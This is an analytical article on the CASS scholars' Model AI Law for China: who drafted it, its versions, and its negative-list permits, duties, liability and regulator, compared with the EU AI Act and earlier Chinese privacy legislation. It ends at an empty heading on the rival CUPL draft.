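# Zhou Hanhua and the CASS Scholars' Model AI Law for China

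## Who wrote the Model AI Law, and who Zhou Hanhua is

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is a complete bill on artificial intelligence that Chinese legal scholars wrote for China's legislators to consult. It has no legal force. Its authors come from many institutions, but the project is based at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing. Zhou Hui (周辉), deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office, leads the project. The group has published three main versions, in August 2023, April 2024 and March 2025.

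China has no single statute on AI. Its regulators issue separate rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would also work towards a general law, and scholars then began to publish their own drafts. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in March 2024 that academics supply two or three such drafts before an important law passes. That month, a rival group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published its own AI bill.

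The first version of the Model AI Law has 73 articles in seven chapters, ranging from general principles and support for industry to the duties of companies, penalties and definitions. Its central provision is a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a government permit. A new National AI Office would keep the list.

Zhou Hui is easy to confuse with Zhou Hanhua (周汉华), a senior scholar who works on the same subjects and is also at the CASS Institute of Law. Zhou Hanhua has taken a different position on AI, arguing in 2024 for small, flexible legislative steps and against one-size-fits-all legislation.

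The evidence that Zhou Hui led the drafting is good. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, a set of expert comments on version 1.0 published the month it was released, identify him as head of the team and chair of a CASS research project on AI ethics and regulation. (This Zhou is Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.) Zhou Hui is also an associate professor at the academy's university. In December 2024 he lectured on AI legislation in Nanchang, and according to Nanchang University's law school (南昌大学法学院, 2025) he listed seven innovations, including a designated AI regulator, a negative list for permits and support for open-source AI. All three are features of the Model AI Law. When a student asked about ethics, he said that ethics review in China is too abstract and too dependent on the individual case, that leading companies have too little practical guidance, and that the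 experts who sit on reviews are not representative or neutral enough. He concluded that China should move towards governing AI by rules.

### Zhou Hanhua and the privacy bill of 2005

Zhou Hanhua made his name in information law well before AI was a legislative subject. In 2001 China's leaders set up a National Informatization Leading Group under Zhu Rongji, then premier, to spread information technology through government and the economy. In 2003 the group's office in the State Council commissioned a CASS team, led by Zhou Hanhua, to work on the protection of personal information. The team studied the privacy laws of the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and other countries, according to *China's Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* (2020), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The team then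 wrote a bill meant to fit Chinese conditions, finished it in 2005 and published its research in three volumes the next year.

The bill never reached the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Zhou Hanhua gave two reasons in an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). First, a government reorganisation in 2008 moved the informatization work from the State Council's office to a bureau inside a ministry, and the effort lost much of its drive. Second, the problem did not yet look urgent. Before 2010, cloud computing, big data and the internet of things had only just emerged, and few people had felt harm from the misuse of their data.

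In the years that followed, legislators added crimes relating to personal information to the Criminal Law in 2009, adopted a decision on protecting information online in 2012 and revised the consumer protection law in 2013. Zhou Hanhua thought these measures either covered a single sector or were too general to carry out. Graham Webster writes in his introduction to the comments on version 1.0 that when the government returned to a comprehensive statute at the end of the decade, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the 2005 text was no longer suitable. Little of that text is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

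A second proposal was also not adopted. Mingli Shi, a privacy lawyer who commented on version 1.0, recalls that Zhou Hanhua was among the scholars who called for a new agency devoted to protecting personal data. The 2021 statute instead put the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in charge of coordination. The market regulator, the industry ministry and the police ministry each kept a share of the supervision.

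Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation, and they use this statute as their example. Most of them also co-wrote version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, so they have a stake in the claim, and the source they cite is the interview in which Zhou Hanhua explains why the 2005 bill stalled. Still, they have a point if the claim is about the experts themselves rather than their drafts. Zhou took part in both legislative efforts, and he saw in the new government draft an idea from a 2018 paper, that a privacy law works best when companies have their own reasons to comply. For instance, the draft told companies to audit their data handling but mostly let them choose when and how. The resemblance does not prove influence, but it suggests that a scholar can stay useful to legislators long after they have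 dropped the scholar's text.

The 2005 bill is a discouraging precedent for the Model AI Law. A State Council office had requested that bill, but it failed after its sponsor had gone and the technology had changed. The Model AI Law came from one of CASS's own research projects, and its authors offer it as reference material. AI is also changing faster than data protection was in 2005.

The same interview took place just after the European Union proposed its AI regulation, and the interviewers asked Zhou Hanhua whether China would follow with more detailed rules. Zhou Hanhua expected more rules but would not say whether they should develop through practice first or go straight into a statute, as in Europe. Zhou Hanhua said that most legal researchers lack the technical knowledge to set detailed tests for whether a deep-learning system is fair or explainable, and that law in such fields cannot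 be too rigid.

### The versions and their authors

Zhou Hui's team released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, the day China's binding rules on public generative AI services, the Interim Measures, came into force. Wang and colleagues and Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) give that date, while Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)”* gives 16 August. The Chinese text circulated on the messaging platform WeChat. Its title page credits only a CASS research group assigned to investigate how China regulates AI and reviews its ethics. Besides Zhou Hui, the only other author named in the early coverage is Wang Jun, who argued that clear and specific obligations would improve the business environment because consumers' distrust was holding the industry back.

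The team had announced from the start that it would revise the text. Version 1.1 appeared on the Institute of Law's website on 7 September 2023. The law firm Akin, in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), summarises it as a draft on safety and the division of responsibilities. Version 1.0 had already covered both, so the changes were probably modest.

Version 2.0 was a larger undertaking. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and some of them advised the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Their advisory work gives the draft a route to officials that publication alone would not. CASS and the Internet Society of China presented it on 16 April 2024 at a conference they hosted with Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities, according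 to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The main additions concerned open-source AI and intellectual property, including the handling of training data and the protection of AI output. Wang and colleagues also list a committee of ethics experts, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in safety, and they describe the revision as a turn towards encouraging innovation.

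Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law hosted by a research association of the China Law Society. In *智能向善的新解法*, a report for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, Yang Xingfang (杨幸芳, 2025) identifies two new features: ethics governance would cover a technology's whole life cycle, and the state would regularly assess its AI policies and adjust them.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* names all thirty of its authors. Zhou Hui comes first and the others, starting with Cao Yanlin, follow in nearly alphabetical order, which fits his role as leader. Not all of them are law professors. Zhu Lingfeng, for example, was the data protection officer of the technology company Dreamsmart Group when the paper by Wang and colleagues appeared in early 2025.

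Zhou Hanhua is not among the thirty. The evidence for the earlier versions is less complete. Version 1.0 credits a research group without listing its members, and Wang and colleagues cite version 2.0 as the work of Zhou Hui and others. Neither credit names Zhou Hanhua or rules out his involvement. As a colleague at the same institute, he could also have commented informally on a draft without being listed. The published credits support attributing the bill to Zhou Hui and his co-authors, but give no grounds for attributing it to Zhou Hanhua.

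### Translations and foreign readers

Most foreign readers first read the Model AI Law in English. Concordia AI organised a translation of version 1.0 within weeks of its release, edited by Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou with help from Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart. DigiChina published it with the Chinese original as *Translation* (2023). A translators' note explains that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The translators wrote "security" where they thought the drafters meant cybersecurity, data security or social stability, "safety" where the meaning seemed closer to how AI safety researchers abroad use the word, and "safety/security" where they saw both. The number of references to AI safety in the English text therefore depends partly on the translators' judgement.

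From version 2.0 on, the drafters themselves published their draft for readers abroad. They released *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) on Zenodo, an open research repository, on the day of the Beijing launch. This multilingual edition had titles in Chinese, English, French and Spanish. In their description, they said they hoped to clarify key terms for comparative debate and give companies some guidance on compliance. A multilingual edition of version 3.0 followed on 28 June 2025. By then, Zhou Hui and colleagues had become more ambitious and presented their bill as a contribution to AI lawmaking worldwide as well as a template for China.

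Foreign analysts have mostly been careful about what they infer from the text. Trivium China, a consultancy, told its readers three days after the release of version 1.0 that policymakers had not written it. Webster called its link to any eventual law uncertain, but valued the draft as an early indication of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the task. Jason Zhou thought it was useful to study the draft's structure and the risks it addresses, given the early stage and the text's origin outside government. He read its provisions on foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and on keeping humans in control of AI as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were coming to share some worries about advanced systems. That inference is about experts' views, so it does not depend on what the legislature does.

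Other contributors to the collection that Webster introduced went further. Dorwart thought the draft offered insight into the approach policymakers might take. Qiheng Chen thought it suggested that the coming Chinese law would be a general one, covering both single-purpose systems and foundation models. They should have given more weight to the history of the 2005 bill. Zhou Hanhua's team had a commission from the State Council's own office, yet the statute came sixteen years later and contained little of the team's text.

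Johanna Costigan, a writer who also contributed to the collection, proposed a test, which is to see how many of the CASS proposals end up in the official bill once it goes to the legislature. Nobody has been able to apply it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, still describes the Model AI Law as a reflection of academic thinking without legal effect, and notes that the authorities have published no official draft to compare it with.

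## How the draft decides which AI needs a permit

AI products on the negative list need a permit. Other products only require filing, which means registering them with the authorities after launch.

"Negative list" is a familiar term in Chinese economic policy. Since 2018, a national list has named the business activities that companies may not enter or may enter only with a licence, and all other activities are open to everyone. The AI list would contain no outright bans, because the regulator could approve anything on it. Johanna Costigan, in the comments from Webster and Zhou, described its contents as off-limits, which is too strong.

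### Getting a permit under version 1.0

Under Article 23, the regulator would write the list based partly on how important an AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider how much harm would be done to national security, the public interest, economic order or the rights of people and organisations if someone attacked, altered or destroyed the AI, or illegally obtained or used it. The draft does not name any products that belong on the list. The National AI Office would lead the work of writing it and would update it periodically.

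The wording closely follows Article 21 of China's Data Security Law of 2021, which uses the same two criteria to grade data. These criteria suit data better than AI. Data mostly becomes dangerous when somebody steals, corrupts or misuses it, but an AI system can also do harm when nobody interferes with it, for instance by giving doctors a wrong diagnosis. The second criterion does not clearly cover that case. The drafters did consider such failures elsewhere, since they would require permit holders to employ people who supervise the AI.

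A company would need the permit before development as well as before sale. Only a legal person established in China could apply, and a Chinese citizen would have to be in charge. An individual programmer could therefore not get a permit, nor could a foreign company without a Chinese subsidiary. (For AI that is off the list, a foreign company would need only an office or a representative in China.) The other conditions concern the applicant's ability to manage risk:

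- dedicated staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance
- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review
- technical safeguards, and an emergency plan that matches the risk
- suitable premises, equipment and funding

The application must document most of this and include a safety assessment of the AI. This is awkward for developers, who cannot assess a system they are not yet allowed to build. The regulator might accept a plan, or an assessment of an earlier model, but the drafters did not specify this.

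The regulator would have ten working days to check the application documents and could ask for corrections. An applicant who failed to supply them without good reason would count as having withdrawn. If the documents were complete, the regulator would have to decide within 45 days, which it could extend once by ten days. In the Chinese text that DigiChina published beside the translation, the first check and the 45 days both run from the day the regulator accepts the application, so a decision should take 55 days at most. The regulator would have to give any refusal in writing, with reasons. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline, so an applicant who heard nothing would still have no permit.

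Each permit would cover a stated scope and period, and the holder could apply for renewal six months before it expired. The holder would need a new permit to go beyond that scope, or if a technical improvement, a new setting or a new group of users changed the AI's risks. This could be the most burdensome rule in the chapter for developers of advanced models, because they release new versions several times a year and would have to apply again for any version that changed the risks, even if it reduced them.

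The regulator could suspend a permit if the holder broke the law and had a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It would then set a deadline for corrections. If the holder missed the deadline, or had another incident or penalty after the suspension, the regulator could revoke the permit. An accident would not be grounds for suspension if the holder had broken no rule, although the regulator would have a separate power to halt risky activities.

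Under Article 73, companies would see the first list at least six months before the law took effect. For later changes, the regulator would only have to publish the new list promptly. The draft sets no notice period for additions and no transitional rule for products already on sale when the regulator adds them. Read literally, Article 24 would make such a product unlawful until its provider obtained a permit, and operating without one could cost the provider up to 4% of its previous year's revenue.

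The draft also gives the name "negative list" to a different list, used to sanction foreign people and organisations. Under Article 59, the regulator could put them on this list if their AI activities harmed China's national security, its public interest or its citizens' rights. It could then restrict or ban their AI work in China. Being listed does not depend on how risky a particular product is.

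### Filing, and what version 2.0 changed

A provider whose product is not on the list would file within ten working days of launching it. The filing includes the provider's contact details, the product's name, form, field of use and algorithm types, the provider's own safety assessment, and a text for publication. If the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to register them and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The provider can keep offering the product in the meantime. It must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

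Version 1.0 required all providers whose products were not on the list to file, even small providers. Version 2.0 would require this only of providers whose services reach a certain number of users, as Zhou Hui (2024) explained in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), a set of essays by several scholars in a Beihang University journal. Anyone who only develops AI would also be exempt. Permits for products on the list would still cover both development and sale.

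The exemption for development changes little, because Article 44 of version 1.0 already placed the filing duty on providers alone. A company that only trained models did not have to file under that version either. The main change is the user threshold, for which Zhou Hui gave no number.

Zhou Hui justifies the arrangement by saying that AI is developing quickly and has great potential. If a law sorted AI into risk grades with unclear boundaries, companies could not plan with confidence and would spend more on compliance. A list is simpler because a company can check whether its product is on it.

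Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, made a related argument for simpler filing for small firms in the same set of essays. Surveys showed that small AI companies in China generally knew little about the existing rules, and Cheng feared that identical duties would favour large companies. The threshold in version 2.0 would spare many small firms from filing, but it depends on the number of users rather than the size of the company. A start-up with a popular app would therefore still have to file, and large companies would be exempt for apps with few users.

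The threshold also makes the negative list more important. Some AI is dangerous even with few users, such as a control system for a single chemical plant. If the list left out such a system, the authorities would still have received a filing for it under version 1.0, but they might not hear of it at all under version 2.0. The regulator would therefore have to think of every such product when writing the list.

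Version 3.0 keeps the negative list. Zhou Hui and colleagues summarise that version as a system of risk-adjusted licensing and registration based on the list. Their summary doesn't include a user threshold, so it is unclear whether the exemptions in version 2.0 carried over unchanged.

### One product on both routes

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to build software that ranks a hospital's emergency patients by how urgently they need treatment. The draft does not settle whether the software belongs on the list. It could well qualify, since emergency care is important to society and tampering with the ranking could kill people. But a regulator might leave it off because nurses make the final decision and a single hospital is a small part of the economy.

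If the list covers the software, the company needs a permit before it starts development. It hires the required staff, sets up its ethics review, applies, and waits up to 55 days. If the permit covers adult patients and the company later wants to include children, it must apply again because children are a new group of users with different symptoms. If the company breaks the safety rules and an attacker then reverses the rankings, the regulator can suspend the permit, and a second incident after that can end it.

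If the software is not on the list, the company does not need a permit under this chapter to build it and sell it to the hospital. Under version 1.0, the company must file within ten working days of launch and include its own safety assessment. Under version 2.0, it might not have to file at all, depending on the threshold and on whether the authorities count the one hospital, the forty nurses or the 60,000 patients a year as users.

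The same software therefore either needs a review before anyone may develop it or, at the lightest, needs no registration. There is no intermediate level of approval. Some general duties, such as safety testing before launch, apply in both cases.

### How the EU sorts AI

Jason Zhou noted that the draft's approach to risk somewhat resembles that of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Act's first article, in Ding Xiaodong's Chinese translation, lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and rules for general-purpose models. In *人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation"), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications describe the Act's approach as a pyramid with four levels of risk.

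The Act's top tier covers prohibited practices, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting their age or disability, and scoring them by their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. A third group of systems mainly has to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems pose minimal risk and carry few duties.

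The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its risk tiers. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this top group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Version 1.0 also gives developers of foundation models special duties, but it sets no computing threshold, and these models need a permit only if the regulator puts them on the list.

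The regulator may find it hard to write the permit list well, because the list consists of products and services, and the developer of a foundation model often does not know what products others will make from it. Suppose another company adapts a general model to rank emergency patients, and that product is on the list. It is fairly clear that this company would need a permit. Whether the original developer would need one too depends on how the regulator words the entry.

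The EU's Act would treat the emergency software differently. An annex of high-risk uses includes systems for ranking emergency patients, so the company would know from the statute that its software was high-risk. The company would not need a government permit. For most uses in that annex, the provider checks its own compliance and registers the system before selling it. The Act also largely exempts research and development until a product reaches the market or goes into use.

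Chinese scholars disagree about whether to regulate AI that early. Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law argued in the Beihang essays that China should regulate AI from development through use, and not wait until it reaches the market as the EU does. But Han would exempt pure scientific research, because university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments and meet data standards. Version 1.0 has no such exemption, so a laboratory would need a permit to develop anything on the list.

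Version 1.0 also has no counterpart to the EU's banned uses, as Hunter Dorwart pointed out. It prohibits some conduct, such as using AI to generate content that incites subversion or ethnic hatred, or using algorithms to compete unfairly, but it does not ban an entire use of AI such as social scoring. If the regulator put social scoring on the list, it could approve or refuse each permit application. In the opening essay of the Beihang set, Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law called for lawmakers to go further and prevent social scoring and the use of AI to detect people's emotions at work or in education. The EU bans both, with medical and safety exceptions for emotion detection.

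The argument for letting a regulator set the categories is that a statute can become outdated. Xu and Zhang criticise the EU for fixing risk levels too rigidly. They argue that self-driving cars may deserve a high-risk label now but not once the technology and the roads have improved. They also fear that a broad reading of the EU's ban on subliminal influence could cover ordinary product recommendations on Douyin or Taobao. They want China to grade each use of AI in context and revise the grade as conditions change.

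This criticism is partly right. The EU can change its bans only by passing new legislation, but the European Commission can amend the annex of high-risk uses without it, within criteria set by the Act. The EU's lawmakers wrote the first version of that annex themselves, whereas under the Chinese draft the regulator would write even the first list.

The EU's timetable also shows how hard it is to keep a detailed statute on schedule. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The original text set August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including emergency triage. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of a reform package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone those rules until December 2027 at the latest, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Commentators at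 Fudan University note that the package would also relax limits on the use of training data, and warn that a hurried AI law may not keep up with the technology. A regulator's list would be easier to correct than a statute, but companies would have less warning of changes.

### Objections to an unwritten list

The most serious criticism of the draft is that nobody can judge it without seeing the list. Jason Zhou wrote that the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what the regulator put on the list, and he thought this would be difficult to decide. He also found the draft unclear on how the regulator would draw up the list and how the permits would fit with the ethics reviews that the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees. Mingli Shi worried that a long, broad or vague list would leave companies uncertain and could slow the technology's development, which the drafters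 wanted to avoid. Shi added that the draft lacked details or criteria for what belongs on the list.

Shi slightly overstates the last point, since Article 23 does contain two criteria. But they are so general that they provide little help in deciding which AI needs a permit. Almost any widely used AI is important to the economy, and almost any AI can do harm if misused. Two sensible regulators applying Article 23 in good faith could produce very different lists, one with ten items and the other with two hundred.

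The drafters have answered this only indirectly. According to Jason Zhou, they wrote in their explanation of version 1.0 that the list was meant to balance safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. This gives the list's aim but not its contents. Zhou Hui later offered a better defence, although he was writing about AI legislation in general. He argued that when a question is not ready for a firm answer, lawmakers should state the principle and leave room to complete the rules later. By this reasoning, the drafters left the list blank on purpose because any list written in 2023 would soon have been out of date.

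This is a good reason to keep the list out of the statute, but it does not explain why the drafters put so few limits on the regulator. They could have required public consultation, a notice period for additions and published reasons for each entry without making the list less flexible. They could also have attached a sample list. The rival CUPL draft also lets a regulator grade AI, but it at least names the kinds of system that count as "critical AI".

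The blank list is also in some tension with Zhou Hui's argument about business expectations, because a list gives companies certainty only once it exists and has specific entries. An entry such as "AI for medical diagnosis with no doctor involved" would tell most companies whether they need a permit, but "AI with a major effect on health" would force them to interpret a vague standard, the same problem Zhou Hui sees in risk grades.

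Chinese regulators have since written a similar list for a different purpose, AI ethics review. Since March 2026, national rules have singled out some activities that may need a review by outside experts. Legal 500 gives three examples: AI that can influence human behaviour, models with a significant effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. Such a list is therefore feasible, but these categories are still broad. The Hangzhou company would have to decide whether its software counts as highly autonomous if a nurse confirms every ranking, and whether that changes if the nurse approves them all without looking on a busy night.

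## Duties, liability and the proposed regulator

Articles 33 to 50 of version 1.0 would place duties on every company that develops or offers AI, whether or not its product needs a permit. Many of these duties depend on whether the company is a developer or a provider. A developer only does research and development, such as designing algorithms or training models. A provider offers AI commercially or to the public, or gives technical support for doing so.

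The Chinese text that accompanies DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) includes the word 仅 ("only") in its definition of a developer. Read literally, the definition excludes companies that both train their own models and sell access to them, as most large AI companies do. These companies would escape the duties that apply to developers alone, including the special duties for foundation models. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and they could fix it by deleting that one character.

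Developers and providers share the basic safety duties. Both must test an AI for security before it goes into use or on sale, watch for risks, repair weaknesses, and keep enough documentation to trace the cause of an accident. Both must prevent harmful bias, developers when they label data and train models, and providers when they manage what goes into the product and what comes out. Providers have the longer list of further duties:

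- telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and labelling deepfakes
- explaining the product's purpose and basic workings before people use it
- assessing risks before and during use, and keeping the records for at least three years
- auditing data, models and outputs at least once every two years
- keeping automatic logs, training staff and protecting the product against attacks
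- giving 30 working days' notice before closing a service, and deleting users' personal information within 30 working days afterwards

If the product is on the negative list, its provider must also make sure people can intervene and take over at any time while it runs on its own.

Developers must help providers with several of these tasks, such as explaining the product and assessing its risks. Qiheng Chen, in the comments from Webster and Zhou, thought this was a clear improvement on the Interim Measures, which treat both kinds of company as service providers. Chen thought it would stop developers from using contracts or claims of business secrecy to avoid responsibility. This is a little too optimistic about secrecy, because Article 38 requires developers to share their risk records only as far as trade secrets remain protected, which would still give a reluctant developer an excuse to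 withhold information.

Under the draft, users would have almost no specific duties. General principles of safety, fairness and lawfulness apply to them, but the chapter on duties has no section for users, and the fines cover only developing and providing AI. For example, a hospital that ignored the provider's instructions would break no detailed rule.

Article 36 gives users a right to an explanation when an AI product has a large effect on someone's rights and interests. But the user is whoever operates the AI, so if a hospital used software to rank emergency patients, the hospital would be the user and the patients could not demand an explanation under the article. Hunter Dorwart pointed out that China's personal information law already contains safeguards against harmful automated decisions, but he knew of no case in which the authorities had enforced them.

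### A defect in the hospital's software

Suppose the Hangzhou company built its emergency software on a foundation model from a developer in Beijing. Because of a flaw in the model, a stray phrase in a patient's notes moves that patient down the ranking. A nurse discovers this after a man with a heart attack has waited two hours. A company in Chengdu uses the same model to sort emergency calls.

Article 34 sets out what happens next:

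1. The Hangzhou company acts immediately to contain the problem. It tells the hospital, and it reports to the authorities what happened, how far the effects reach, what it has done and how the hospital can limit the damage.
2. It also tells the Beijing developer, which must assess the model at once.
3. If the developer finds that the flaw arose during development, it warns the Chengdu company and all other providers that use the model. It must suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem.
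4. The Chengdu company takes its own measures to control the risk.

This chain is one of the best parts of the draft, because the Chengdu company would otherwise have no way of knowing about an accident in a Hangzhou hospital. But it has gaps. The Hangzhou company only has to report to the authorities after an incident, so if the nurse had spotted the flaw before it harmed anyone, the two companies could have repaired it without telling the regulator. The Hangzhou company would also not have to tell the hospital if its repair effectively prevented real harm, unless the regulator ordered it to.

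Article 34 uses terms such as "immediately" and "in a timely manner" instead of fixed deadlines. Chinese regulators have been more exact elsewhere. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a February 2025 notice gave carmakers 48 hours to report a collision that happened while a driver-assistance system was in use, or 24 hours if it caused casualties or had a major social impact.

The suspension rule is too broad because it applies to any unsolved problem from the development stage, however small. Suddenly losing the software on a busy night might put more of a hospital's patients at risk than a rare ranking error would. The rule can also be too weak. If the Hangzhou company runs its own copy of the model, the Beijing developer cannot switch it off. The hospital has no duty to stop using the software.

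Under Article 66 of the draft, developers and providers must pay compensation when their AI harms someone and they have not fulfilled their duties under the law, unless they prove that they were not at fault. This presumption of fault means that victims do not have to prove negligence, which would be very hard without the companies' internal records. But victims may still have to show that a company failed in one of its duties, and the draft does not specify who must prove that. If victims must, the presumption will help them much less, because they would need the same records to prove it.

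If the developer carelessly skipped its security tests and the Hangzhou company was not at fault, the developer pays. If both were at fault, both are liable, but Article 66 has no rule for dividing the damages between them. If both fulfilled their duties, neither pays under this article, even though the model was defective. The family could still sue the hospital under China's Civil Code if its staff were at fault.

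### Fines, and how to avoid them

The regulator could punish the companies whether or not the family sued. It would first order corrections, give a warning and confiscate illegal gains, and it could suspend the service. A company that refused to make the corrections would face a fine of up to 1 million RMB (about $140,000). In serious cases, the fine could reach 50 million RMB or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the company could lose its business licence. The managers responsible would pay fines of up to 100,000 RMB each, or up to 1 million RMB in serious cases.

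These penalties apply to violations of Articles 34 to 51. That range leaves out Article 33, which requires companies to test AI before launch, and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own duties. The chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50, so the drafters probably renumbered the articles and forgot to update the reference. They made a similar mistake in the penalty for working without a permit, which refers to an article about answering the public's questions. These errors are easy to correct, but as the text stands, a company could skip its tests without risking a fine under the general rule.

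The Model AI Law also gives companies several ways to reduce or avoid punishment. In setting a fine, the regulator would consider whether the company acted deliberately, limited the damage, reported the problem and followed recognised standards. It would also publish a list of minor violations that it would not penalise, and run a "sandbox" in which companies could test products under supervision with reduced liability.

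Article 69 goes furthest, exempting a company that broke the law from administrative punishment if its compliance programme passed an evaluation. If the violation was a crime, prosecutors could decide not to charge the company. The aim is sensible, since a company that repairs its procedures protects future patients better than one that only pays a fine. But the article makes no exception for serious harm, and it does not say who evaluates the programme or whether it must predate the violation. The Beijing developer could fail to warn the Chengdu company, set up a good programme after a second death, and then ask for the exemption.

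### Foundation models and open source

Article 43 adds special duties for developers of foundation models. They must manage risks to national security and the public, set fair rules for companies that build on their models, and stop serving companies that seriously violate the law. They must also set up an independent body, consisting mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. Each year, the developer must publish a social responsibility report. Jason Zhou described this report as the work of the independent body, but in the Chinese text the developer publishes it.

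Much of the draft's Article 43 resembles Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires the largest internet platforms to have an outside supervisory body, fair rules and regular reports. Chen also saw foundation model companies as gatekeepers. The comparison makes sense for a company whose model thousands of others rely on. But Article 58 covers only platforms with very many users and complex businesses, while Article 43 covers all foundation models, a term version 1.0 does not define. A university team that released a small model would need its own supervisory body. The draft also does not specify who would choose the body's members, what they could inspect or whether they could stop a project, so a large company could probably set up a body with little influence.

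Chen's main criticism was that version 1.0 had no separate rules for open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Researchers who release such models often cannot afford to keep meeting legal requirements, and their models put competitive pressure on the dominant companies. Article 43 is also poorly suited to open-source models, because a developer cannot stop serving someone who already has a copy.

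The drafters addressed this in version 2.0. Zhou Hui explained that people who offer AI free and as open source could have their liability reduced or removed "under certain conditions", but did not list the conditions. These matter a great deal because they could give developers a reason to test for safety, for example by requiring them to publish their safety tests before they qualify for the exemption. Version 2.0 also protects those who have acted with due diligence. This may change little for compensation claims, since Article 66 of version 1.0 already excuses companies that prove they were not at fault. It could matter more for fines, where version 1.0 treats the absence of fault as one factor among several.

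Version 3.0 would add a "safe harbour", a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Zhou Hui and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation and accountability in generative AI, especially when it is unclear what caused the harm or who was responsible. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes it as covering providers' "infringement liability". This is the usual translation of 侵权责任, a Chinese legal term that covers physical injury as well as copyright infringement, so the phrase alone does not show whether the Hangzhou company could use the safe harbour against the family. There is a good case for protecting a chatbot provider that promptly removes a user's defamatory text, but a much weaker one for protecting a provider of medical software, because the patient did not cause the error and cannot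 prevent it.

The new version also gives end users rights, protects whistleblowers, and provides tax incentives and outside evaluation services for small firms. Whistleblower protection could partly fill the gap in Article 34, since an engineer who knew of a hidden flaw could report it even when the company had no duty to.

### One regulator or many

Version 1.0 would put a new National AI Office in charge of writing rules and standards, issuing permits, monitoring risks, handling complaints, investigating violations and imposing fines. Provinces and major cities would have their own AI authorities. Article 12 makes the office responsible for developing AI as well as managing it, which could make it reluctant to stop a successful product.

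The drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing the water", where many agencies claim authority over the same matter. AI regulation in China already has this problem. In March and April 2025, Bird & Bird recorded rules on labelling AI content, issued by the internet regulator and other departments, and rules on AI weather services, issued jointly by the internet regulator and the meteorological administration. The notice to carmakers came from the industry ministry and the market regulator. Cheng Ying wrote in the Beihang essays that companies commonly struggled to tell how official evaluations of large models related to ethics reviews, and that the two partly overlapped.

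Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. In Shi's view, it would need explicit powers to investigate, make rules and enforce them, and the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Otherwise the result could resemble privacy regulation, where supervision is still divided even though one agency is responsible for coordinating it. Version 1.0 partly meets the first condition but not the second. Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities" and takes no power away from any of them. The Hangzhou company would therefore deal with the National AI Office in addition to the health, medical device and internet authorities.

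Chen's more basic objection was that agencies already regulate competition, privacy and the industries that use AI, so the drafters need to identify harms that those agencies cannot handle. One plausible example is the flaw in the Beijing model, which affects a hospital and an emergency call centre in different provinces. An agency that supervises only one of them would miss part of the problem. This supports a central office for foundation models and for sharing information about accidents, but it is a weaker argument for having the same office license medical software.

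The later versions keep a designated regulator, but it is unclear whether they still call it the National AI Office. Zhou Hui's essay on version 2.0 refers to the "national authority in charge of AI" (国家人工智能主管机关), which would set up a committee of ethics experts. Version 1.0 names the National AI Office only once and uses the same phrase repeatedly in later articles, so the essay's wording does not show that the name changed. For version 3.0, Zhou Hui and colleagues refer only to "technically capable supervisory bodies". The plural might mean that they now accept several regulators, or it might just include local ones.

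### How the CUPL draft differs

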